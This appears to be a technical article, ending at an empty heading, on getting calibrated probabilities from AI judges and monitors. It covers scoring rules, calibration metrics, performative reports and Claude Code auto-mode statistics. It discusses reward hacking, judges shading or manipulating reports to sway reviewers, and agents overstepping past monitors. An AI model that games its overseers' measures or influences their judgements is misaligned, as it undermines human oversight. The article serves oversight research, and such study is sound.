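# Eliciting calibrated probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts from AI overseers

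## What a probability adds to a yes/no verdict

An AI judge is a language model that assesses another AI model's output, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a reply would help someone do harm, or whether a command is safe to run. Developers use judges because AI models produce far more output than people have time to read, including some that few people could check at all. The simplest judgement is a binary verdict, such as correct or incorrect. A judge can also return a probability, such as 0.8 that the answer is correct.

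Judges have three main uses. In training, the judge's assessment serves as a reward, a score that steers what the other model learns. As a filter, the judge sits between a model and the outside world and lets through only what it approves. As an alarm, it reads finished work and alerts a person when something looks wrong. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI runs this kind of alarm on its own coding agents and that the company's safety and security staff review the alerts.

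Many programmers now use the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the agent used to stop and ask permission. In auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The model first answers with one word, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only if the answer is yes does it review the same material again, this time reasoning at length. On a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the first stage alone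 let 6.6% through, and the two stages together let through 17%, or about nine.

Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, each of whom encountered one clearly dangerous command partway through a session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a mock environment and not on their own code, but the gap is still very large.

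### Supervising what one cannot fully check

A careful engineer with enough time could check any one of those commands, but other work is harder to check however much time there is. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that the supervisor cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two framings of it. Dario Amodei and co-authors wrote in 2016 of making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Samuel Bowman and co-authors wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it what the code will do. Proposed methods mostly try to reduce a hard judgement like this to easier ones that people, or weaker models that people trust, can make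 reliably. *Comprehension Audits* notes that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using one of these methods in production.

The stakes are highest when the judge's scores are used as a training reward. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. The judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over many questions. In the older method, the scores came from a model fitted to human comparisons of answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as increasingly replacing those human labels with automated judges. Because the procedure doesn't refer directly to truth or safety, it reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including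 answers the judge scores highly by mistake.

The policy can then raise its measured reward by exploiting errors in the measure instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects cases from across machine learning. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there collecting points, on fire and crashing into other boats, without finishing the race. In another case, people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This requires no intention to deceive, because the training reinforced whatever scored well. The claw is the closer parallel to an AI judge because its reward was an observer's opinion. *Automated alignment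 is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that when systems learn from approval, the errors that remain are concentrated among those the reviewer is least likely to catch.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Suppose a judge has to assess whether a proof is correct. Its credence is the probability it gives to the proof being correct. If the judge answers "yes" whenever its credence is above one half, then credences of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same verdict, even though the first is barely better than a coin flip and the second leaves a 1% chance of error. Both proofs earn the same reward and pass the same filter. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating LLM Judges* that people relying on the judge then can't tell firm judgements from guesses, so they have to either trust every verdict or check every one by hand.

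Before a language model prints "yes" or "no", it computes a probability for each word, but a yes/no verdict often discards this information. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the printed verdict a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the model's probability.

Yes/no verdicts lose information when they leave answers of different quality tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) imagines four candidate answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four its top mark, the choice among them is random, and the expected quality is about 0.74 instead of the 0.90 available from the best answer.

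Ties also waste the time of human reviewers. Let $\pi$ be the share of all answers that are wrong, $b$ the share that people have time to review, and $R$ the share of all the errors that end up in the reviewed pile. Gulati and Wunder show that the error rate among the answers nobody reviewed is

$$\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers have time to check 50. A yes/no judge rejects 200 answers, 80 of which are wrong. The verdicts don't rank those 200, so reviewers pick 50 at random and find about 20 errors, which leaves 8.4% of the unreviewed answers wrong. If the judge reports probabilities instead, reviewers can check the 50 answers it rates least likely to be correct. If 40 of those are wrong, the same amount of review leaves 6.3% of the unreviewed answers wrong. The gain comes entirely from the ranking, so if the probabilities were just noise within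 the rejected 200, reviewers would do no better than by picking at random.

A judge that answers yes or no has also applied some probability threshold, and nobody outside can see which. If letting a destructive command through does 99 times the damage of a needless block, it makes sense to block whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%. In auto mode, Anthropic set the balance between misses and needless blocks partly through the wording of the judge's final instruction. If the judge gave accurate probabilities instead, developers could move the threshold directly without changing the judge.

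A credence is different from a grade, though the two are easily confused. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, reasonably objects that yes/no verdicts have no room for a statement that the evidence largely supports but that contains a minor inaccuracy, and replaces them with a five-level scale. The five levels measure how well the evidence supports a statement. A judge that is nearly certain an answer is half right would grade it 0.5, but its credence in the claim "this answer is half right" would be close to 1. A credence needs a claim that is either true or false, because otherwise there is no outcome to compare it with.

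### Calibration and discrimination

A single probability is hard to fault, even once the outcome is known. If a judge gives a proof a 0.7 probability of being correct and the proof turns out to have a hole, 0.7 may still have been a sensible estimate. Testing calibration therefore requires many judgements. A judge is calibrated if 70% of the claims to which it assigns 70% are true, and likewise for every other probability it uses.

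The usual measure of how far a judge falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the judgements into groups, or bins, of similar stated probability. In each bin one takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of claims that were true, and then one averages the gaps, counting large bins for more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it as

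$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of judgements, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, "acc" the share that were true and "conf" the average stated probability. Say a judge gives 0.9 to fifty answers of which forty are correct, and 0.6 to another fifty of which thirty are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

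Discrimination is a different property. It is how well the judge ranks true claims above false ones, whatever numbers it uses. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

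A judge can have either property without the other. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a clear example, in which every answer gets a confidence score of 0.6 and 60% of the answers are right. That score is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The table compares this judge with two other invented judges on the same 100 answers, 60 of them correct.

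| Judge | What it reports | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for everything | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid | 0.52 for each correct answer, 0.51 for each wrong one | 0.49 | 1 |
| Informative | 0.9 for 50 answers (45 correct), 0.3 for the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.81 |

The timid judge ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. One could fix them with a few labelled examples, by reading 0.52 as "certainly correct" and 0.51 as "certainly wrong". Such rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can fix calibration without changing the AUC. Rescaling can't help the constant judge rank answers, because that judge gives every answer the same probability.

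The timid judge also shows that ECE depends on the choice of bins. The 0.49 in the table comes from treating 0.51 and 0.52 as separate bins. With bins a tenth wide, which are common, both values fall into the same bin. The average report there is 0.516, the share correct is 0.6, and the ECE drops to about 0.08. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this sensitivity, and also that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always predicting the average accuracy, as the constant judge does. AUC can mislead too. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, it reflects the share of errors caught averaged over every possible review budget, from nothing to everything. Somebody who can review only one answer in twenty needs to know the share caught at that budget, where two judges with the same AUC may differ a lot.

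Researchers disagree about whether discrimination or calibration should take priority. Yona and colleagues want evaluations to put discrimination first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Much of the disagreement depends on what the judge is for. A team that always reviews the 50 most doubtful answers needs only the ranking. Calibration also matters when the number itself is used, whether it is compared with a threshold based on the consequences of errors, used as a reward, or averaged with other inputs.

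### Three separate questions about a judge's numbers

If a judge's training rewards it only for being on the correct side of 0.5, a report of 0.6 gets the same reward as a report of 1.0, so the judge has no incentive to report its exact credence. Proper scoring rules provide that incentive because the judge gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes.

Even an honest judge's probabilities may not match frequencies. A judge may sincerely report 0.9 on claims that hold 70% of the time, and only a comparison with known outcomes will show the error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers who use models as judges routinely assume the confidence is calibrated and don't check. Good calibration on one set of claims may also not carry over to another, because calibration depends on both the judge and the population of claims.

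A judge's probabilities may stop being calibrated once a model is trained against them. Suppose that a judge gives 0.95 to 1,000 answers and 950 of them are correct, which is perfect calibration. The 50 wrong answers share some feature that misleads the judge. A policy trained against this judge receives 0.95 for any answer with that feature, and if such answers are easier to produce than correct ones, training may drift towards them. Most of the answers that the judge scores at 0.95 could then be wrong, even though the judge hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues likewise note that an evaluation that scores a fixed set of outputs cannot detect a failure that appears only under optimisation.

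## Scoring rules that make honest probabilities the best report

A scoring rule compares a stated probability with the outcome and returns a number. Here $p$ is the judge's credence in a claim, $r$ is the probability it reports, and $y$ is the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The scores below are losses, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than one's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. It traces the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

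The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, $(r-y)^2$, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. With probability $p$ the claim is true and the judge loses $(1-r)^2$. Otherwise it loses $r^2$. The expected loss is therefore

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

(Both sides multiply out to $r^2-2pr+p$.) The judge's report $r$ doesn't affect $p(1-p)$. The other term, $(r-p)^2$, is zero when $r=p$ and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one.

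A judge with a credence of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1.0.

Squaring the error matters because the absolute error $|r-y|$, which looks just as reasonable, can reward exaggerated reports. Under absolute error, the same judge would expect to lose $0.7-0.4r$, which is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.0. Any credence above one half makes 1.0 the best report, so training on this score pushes the judge back towards yes/no verdicts. Levinstein (2017) gives an even odder example in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, in which one ball is drawn from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Under absolute error, a person who gives each colour a probability of zero has a lower loss than a person who gives each one third, whichever ball is drawn. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the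 Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, point out that a recent reward for language models, based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper.

The scoring rule works even if the judge doesn't want a good score, because training adjusts the model towards reports that lost less on past claims. If the model can't tell a thousand claims apart and 700 of them are true, it gets the lowest total Brier loss by reporting 0.7 for each.

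### From one threshold to all of them

In section 1's example of a destructive command, the threshold for accepting was a 0.99 probability of safety. In general, let $t$ be the threshold, so that we accept a claim when $r>t$. The penalty is $t$ for accepting a false claim and $1-t$ for rejecting a true one. The expected penalty is then $(1-p)t$ for accepting and $p(1-t)$ for rejecting, and it is lower for accepting exactly when $p>t$.

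Now suppose nobody knows which threshold the judge's report will face, and average the charge over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the claim is false, the judge pays at every threshold below its report. If the claim is true, it pays at every threshold above:

$$\int_0^r t\,dt=\frac{r^2}{2},\qquad \int_r^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-r)^2}{2}.$$

This is half the Brier score. The Brier score tests a credence at every threshold with equal weight, whereas a yes/no verdict is a test at only one.

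Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) proved more generally that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a true-or-false claim is a weighted average of these threshold charges. The scores differ only in how much weight each threshold gets. A score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. The three standard scores compare as follows.

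| Score | Loss if true | Loss if false | Weight on threshold $t$ | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(1-r)^2$ | $r^2$ | $2$ | 1 |
| Log | $-\ln r$ | $-\ln(1-r)$ | $\dfrac{1}{t(1-t)}$ | unbounded |
| Spherical | $1-\dfrac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}$ | $1-\dfrac{1-r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{(2t^2-2t+1)^{3/2}}$ | 1 |

Leonard Savage had described the same family geometrically in 1971, by plotting an honest judge's expected loss against its credence $p$. For the Brier score this gives the curve $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half. A fixed report $r$ has an expected loss of $r^2+(1-2r)p$, a straight line that touches the curve at $p=r$ and lies above it everywhere else, so misreporting raises the expected loss. Any concave curve gives a proper score in this way. If part of the curve is straight, though, all the reports along that part share one line and the judge has no reason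 to prefer the true one. Scoring a judge only on whether its verdict was right gives two straight segments that meet at one half, so that score is proper but not strictly proper.

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and they can rank the same two judges differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) states that there is no obvious reason to prefer any one in general. Levinstein argues that the choice should depend on the decisions one expects to face. Whether to carry an umbrella depends on probabilities near the middle, where the spherical score puts most of its weight. A 0.01 chance that one's house burns down calls for different insurance than a 0.0001 chance, so the log score fits better there. The fit is still imperfect, because almost nobody would act differently on a chance of one in a million than on one in ten million.

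One can also design the weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents' forecasts of their own success by weighting each threshold $t$ in proportion to $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. The score is strictly proper for any exponents that leave some weight on every range of thresholds. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives the Brier score, and a large $\alpha$ moves the weight towards 1, where the threshold for destructive commands lies.

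### What a Brier score is made of

An average Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. One can separate them with the identity from the honesty proof. Collect all the claims that received the same report $r_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of them that were true. The average loss in that group is $(r_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over the groups, with $n_k$ claims in each, $N$ in total and an overall share $\bar o$ of true claims, gives

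$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(r_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the share of true claims differs between groups, and higher resolution lowers the loss. The third depends only on the base rate, the overall share of true claims. The terms below are for section 1's three invented judges, with 60% of the answers correct.

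| Judge | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Timid | 0.242 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.242 |
| Informative | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The constant judge and the timid judge get almost the same score, but rescaling their reports would bring the timid judge's score down to zero and couldn't improve the constant judge's. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore look at the terms of the score as well as the total. Resolution, unlike AUC, ignores whether higher reports go with true or false claims, so a judge that reports 0 for every true claim and 1 for every false one has full resolution and an AUC of zero.

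The base-rate term makes scores from different test sets hard to compare. If 90% of the answers in a set are correct, a judge that always reports 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.09. The same score would be excellent on a set where half the answers are correct. Forecasters often correct for this with a skill score, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier version, the gain from misreporting approaches zero as the number of forecasts grows, so a skill score is safer for summarizing a large test than for rewarding a judge on a small batch.

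### Bounded and unbounded penalties

The Brier loss is at most 1, but the log loss has no upper limit. A judge that gives a true claim a probability of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6, one that gives it 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one that gives it zero has an infinite loss.

Steep penalties are useful when the probabilities that matter are extreme. Suppose a judge's credence that a command is safe is 0.99, but it reports 0.9999, understating the danger a hundredfold. Under the Brier score, this adds about 0.0001 to its expected loss, exactly as much as reporting 0.5099 with a credence of 0.5. Under the log score, it adds 0.036, about 185 times as much as the misreport near 0.5. Training on the Brier score therefore gives a model very little incentive to estimate small risks accurately, even though much of a safety judge's work involves small risks.

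A few cases can dominate the average log loss. If someone mislabels one claim in a thousand, and the judge gave the recorded outcome a probability of one in a million, that claim adds 0.014 to the average log loss but only 0.001 to the average Brier loss. Some developers limit this effect by clipping extreme reports. Clipping reports to between 0.001 and 0.999 keeps each penalty under 7, but the score then can't distinguish 0.999 from 0.999999. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, that when a model is rewarded for correct answers as well, an unbounded penalty can give it a higher expected reward for a wrong answer.

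### When nobody learns the outcome, or learns it wrongly

Every score above depends on $y$, so none can be computed if nobody ever finds out whether the claim was true. The section on markets covers schemes that reward a judge even then. More often, people check some claims and not others. If reviewers check only the outputs a judge rejects, the judge can avoid any loss by approving everything. Choosing what to check at random, regardless of the report, restores the incentive to report honest probabilities, because it scales every report's expected loss by the same factor.

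Faulty labels are worse than missing ones. A judge scored against labels does best by predicting the label. Let $a$ be the chance that a labeller marks a true claim as false, and $b$ the chance that they mark a false claim as true. The report with the lowest expected loss is

$$r=p(1-a)+(1-p)b.$$

Suppose a judge finds a well-hidden hole in a proof and gives the proof a 2% chance of being correct, but 90% of labellers would miss the hole, and labellers reject 5% of correct proofs. If the judge is scored against the labels with a strictly proper rule, its best report is 0.90, even though it believes the proof is almost certainly wrong. Such reports would also pass a calibration test against the same labels.

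If the error rates were known and the same for every claim, solving the equation for $p$ would undo the distortion. But they vary from claim to claim, and $b$ is highest for the most persuasive errors, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch. More labels of the same kind don't help, so at least some outcomes must come from a source that persuasion doesn't affect, such as running the code or checking the proof by computer.

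### Reports that change the outcome

The honesty proof assumes that $p$ stays the same whichever $r$ the judge reports. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes, John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and most later work has kept it. Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes what happens.

A judge's reports could easily influence the labels they are scored against. For example, human reviewers who see the judge's report $r$ before they label an answer might mark it correct with probability $0.3+0.5r$. Only a report of 0.6 is still accurate after the reviewers have seen it, and its expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the judge reports 1.0 instead, the reviewers approve the answer only 80% of the time, but the expected loss falls to 0.20 because the false report makes the outcome more predictable.

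In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that every strictly proper score has situations in which the only self-consistent report is not the best one. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect outcomes, the best report is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated random situations with five possible outcomes, scored with the Brier score, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities that resulted from it and 0.15 away from the self-consistent report. These simulations used toy models in which every effect was linear, so they give little indication of how large the error would be for a real judge.

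Self-consistency doesn't always single out one forecast either. In their example, a newspaper AI forecasts a bank run and readers react to the forecast, so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be the correct probability if published. The expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. All three forecasts are honest, but 0.1 and 0.9 score better than 0.6 and equal to each other, even though the bank very likely survives in one case and very likely fails in the other.

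Changing the score helps only a little. For true-or-false claims, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that keep the best report arbitrarily close to accurate if the report's influence has a known limit. But the stakes under these scores vary exponentially, so a model trained on them may be far less accurate near one half than near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had also found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a more specific two-outcome model.

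Changing the training works better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if training holds the outcomes fixed while improving the report, then collects new outcomes and repeats. In the reviewer example, the judge starts by reporting 1.0, reviewers approve 80% of the answers, and training moves the report to 0.8. Reviewers approve 70% in the next round and 65% in the one after that, and the reports settle at 0.6. The judge is never rewarded for influencing the reviewers. Hiding its reports from them would be simpler still.

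When the judge's report decides whether a command runs, the report can't be hidden from the system that acts on it. Suppose the claim is "this command will cause damage" and the judge reports 0.9. The system blocks the command, no damage occurs, and the judge takes a squared-error penalty of 0.81 even though its warning was sound. Had it reported 0.05, the command would have run and probably done the damage. No report here matches the probability of damage once the system has acted on it. The claim has to be "this command would cause damage if it ran", and someone has to run a sample of the blocked commands on a disposable copy of the machine to see whether they do damage.

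### Attitudes to risk and other stakes

A proper scoring rule makes the honest probability the best report for a judge that maximizes its average score. A risk-averse judge will instead hedge by reporting a probability closer to 0.5. Suppose a judge is paid 1 minus its Brier loss and its utility is the square root of that payment, so moving from a bad result to a middling one adds more utility than an equal move from middling to good. If its credence is 0.7, its best report is about 0.65.

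Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward, so it should avoid this problem of human forecasters, but developers can reintroduce it through the training procedure. Suppose the procedure samples ten reports on the same claim and reinforces only the one that scores best. If such claims are true 70% of the time, the highest report wins 70% of the time and the lowest wins the rest. The procedure never reinforces an honest report of 0.7 in the middle of the batch, so training pushes reports towards the extremes.

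The judge may also gain something from its report apart from the score. Suppose it earns a bonus of $0.2r$ for approving work, perhaps because users rate agreeable judges more highly. It now minimises $(r-p)^2-0.2r$, and its best report is $p+0.1$, capped at 1. A small bonus can shift the report this much because the Brier loss is nearly flat around the honest report, where an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss. The honest report is best under a proper score, but only by a small margin, so a judge with any substantial interest in what happens next could gain more by shading its numbers than it would lose in score.

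### LawZero's disinterested predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such interests from arising. Their proposal, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes a model that assigns probabilities to statements and has no stake in which ones come true. The model is trained to give the probability that follows from a fixed body of data and a broad prior (the probabilities one starts from before seeing the data). The central rule is that training may not reward or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This rule also covers the choice among saved versions of the model, so developers couldn't deploy several versions and keep the one with the smallest error in use. They could record what happened after deployment, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

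The predictor can still forecast what would happen if the system released one of its predictions, but training must not let those effects feed back into the prediction. When several predictions would be self-consistent, as with the bank run, separate code chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit. The same code can withhold an answer if the predicted risk of harm from releasing it is too high.

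The safety argument bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. At any given level of training loss, some share of the possible predictors is dangerous. If $R$ is the largest such share and $C$ is the factor by which training can increase it, the probability is at most $C\times R$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger either very badly or in a coordinated way over many questions, and random errors are rarely coordinated like that. They expect $C$ to be small because training has no signal that favours harm.

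The inequality is nearly trivial, and the argument depends entirely on two quantities that nobody has measured. The argument also leaves out honest mistakes, which matter when a judge decides whether actions go ahead, because overlooking one deletion may be enough to cause serious harm. It doesn't carry over easily to the judges now in use, either. A training stage that used a proper score on a fixed set of labels would satisfy the central rule. But the judge would start out as a language model that had learned from human text and human approval, and Bengio and colleagues regard both as likely sources of hidden goals. Their own predictor would not start from such a model.

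The proposal also addresses faulty labels. The data would record "this reviewer wrote that the proof is correct" as an event, and the predictor would have to infer whether the separate statement "the proof is correct" is true. In the same way, it could learn that the Flat Earth Society says the Earth accelerates upwards without treating that claim as true. Bengio and colleagues hope that facts explain what many different sources say better than any account of the sources alone, so that training favours a predictor that keeps the two kinds of statement apart. They present this as a premise to test, and they accept that they haven't fully solved the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned. For the proof with the hidden hole, the predictor would have to learn from other evidence, such as machine-checked proofs, that reviewers tend to miss holes of that kind.

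## Reading a probability out of an AI judge

Most developers who use an AI judge write instructions for a general-purpose language model instead of training one, then read its verdict. They can still get a probability from it in several ways.

| Method | What the developer reads | Access needed | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of "yes" as the model's next word | Token probabilities, which some companies withhold | One short call |
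| Stated confidence | A number the model writes, such as 80% | Text output only | One call, a few extra words |
| Repeated sampling | The share of "yes" over several runs | Text output only | Often ten calls |
| Stake | How much play money the model bets on its verdict | Text output only | One call, plus keeping accounts |
| Probe | A small classifier's output, computed from the model's activations (its internal numbers) | The model's weights and thousands of labelled verdicts | Almost nothing after training |

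### The probability of "yes"

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Take a judge that has to answer yes or no straight away, and let $q(v)$ be the probability it computes for token $v$ at that point. The credence is

$$p=\frac{\sum_{v\in Y}q(v)}{\sum_{v\in Y}q(v)+\sum_{v\in N}q(v)},$$

where $Y$ contains the tokens that mean yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", and $N$ those that mean no. If the "yes" tokens have a total probability of 0.72, the "no" tokens 0.18 and everything else 0.10, the credence is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023) scored factual statements with this formula, and *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used the probability of "Yes" from a specially trained model to rank solutions.

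Token probabilities can give a much higher AUC than the printed verdict. Gulati and Wunder had three small open models judge their own answers to problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). Across the six combinations of model and problem set, the AUCs were 0.52 to 0.70 for the printed verdicts and 0.70 to 0.87 for the token probabilities behind them. Commercial services that provide token probabilities usually return only the top 20, but that limit changed the AUC by less than 0.0001.

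The weakness is that between 68% and 96% of these probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Their ranking can still be accurate, because 0.999 is still below 0.9999, but a judge that assigns 99% confidence to nearly every verdict is calibrated only if nearly all its verdicts are right.

### Averaging over a scale of marks

A judge that gives marks instead of verdicts also has a probability for each possible mark. Say that on a scale of 1 to 5 it gives one answer a 45% chance of a 5, 40% of a 4 and 15% of a 3, and gives another answer 50%, 45% and 5%. The most likely mark is 5 for both, so they tie, but the expected marks are 4.30 and 4.45. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, built a general method on this idea. Their judge marks on a 20-point scale, with letters standing for the marks so that each is a single token. The score is the expected mark, averaged over $K$ repeated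 evaluations and $C$ separate criteria:

$$R=\frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g=1}^{20}p_{c,k}(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $p_{c,k}(v_g)$ is the probability of the $g$-th letter in that evaluation and $\phi(v_g)$ is the mark it stands for.

The test used pairs of attempts at command-line programming tasks, one successful and one failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 26.7% of the pairs tied on ordinary marks and none tied on expected marks. A single evaluation with expected marks ranked 74.7% of the pairs correctly, about as many as averaging 16 evaluations with ordinary marks. Averaging 16 evaluations with expected marks raised the figure to 77.5%.

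In 100 repeated judgements of one pair, ordinary marks on a five-point scale favoured the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected marks on the same scale favoured the successful attempt 69 times and the failed one 31 times. On a 20-point scale, the split improved to 77 and 23. If coin flips had settled the ties, ordinary marks would have been right about 56 times, so the probabilities contained extra information about this pair.

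The gain is less clear for models whose token probabilities are hidden, such as GPT-5.5. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write out its reasoning, then gave that reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read Gemini's token probabilities. This ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number marks. But they count a pair as correct only if the successful attempt scores strictly higher, so they count GPT-5.5's ties, which make up 10.9% of the pairs, as errors. Breaking those ties at random would bring GPT-5.5's own marks to about 80.4%. The same holds at every number of repetitions they report, so the second model seems to only add a way to break ties here.

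Kwok and colleagues measured how well their scores rank attempts, although they describe the scores as better calibrated. An expected mark of 15 out of 20 doesn't mean a 75% chance of being correct. The paper also converts the scores into a probability that one attempt beats another, by rescaling each score to between 0 and 1 and applying a logistic function to the difference. This probability can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, even when one attempt gets the highest possible score and the other gets the lowest. This cap does no harm when choosing the best of several attempts, but it makes the output unsuitable as a credence.

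### Asking for a number

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge how likely the claim is to be true. In March 2026, Landesberg compared this with token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers to chat prompts. In one version, the judge answered "A" or "B" and Landesberg read the token probabilities. In the other, the prompt asked for the probability that A was better. The table sorts each set of probabilities into five bins and compares the average probability in each bin with how often A was better according to the reference labels.

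| Bin | Stated average | A was better | Token average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages count every bin equally, whereas the ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it. Most of the token probabilities were in the two end bins, where the gaps are about 0.3 and 0.4, so weighting would probably raise their average gap. Landesberg attributes the difference between the two methods to timing: a token probability reflects the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer, while asking for a number makes it consider its uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison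 doesn't test it.

The stated probabilities weren't good either. A won less often when the judge put its chance of winning at 0.69 than at 0.43, although this could be partly noise, since there were only 490 pairs across five bins. In a separate test, Landesberg asked a judge for 95% confidence intervals around its marks, and only 74% of the intervals contained the reference mark. Models also favour certain numbers. When asked for marks from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values.

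### Running the judge several times

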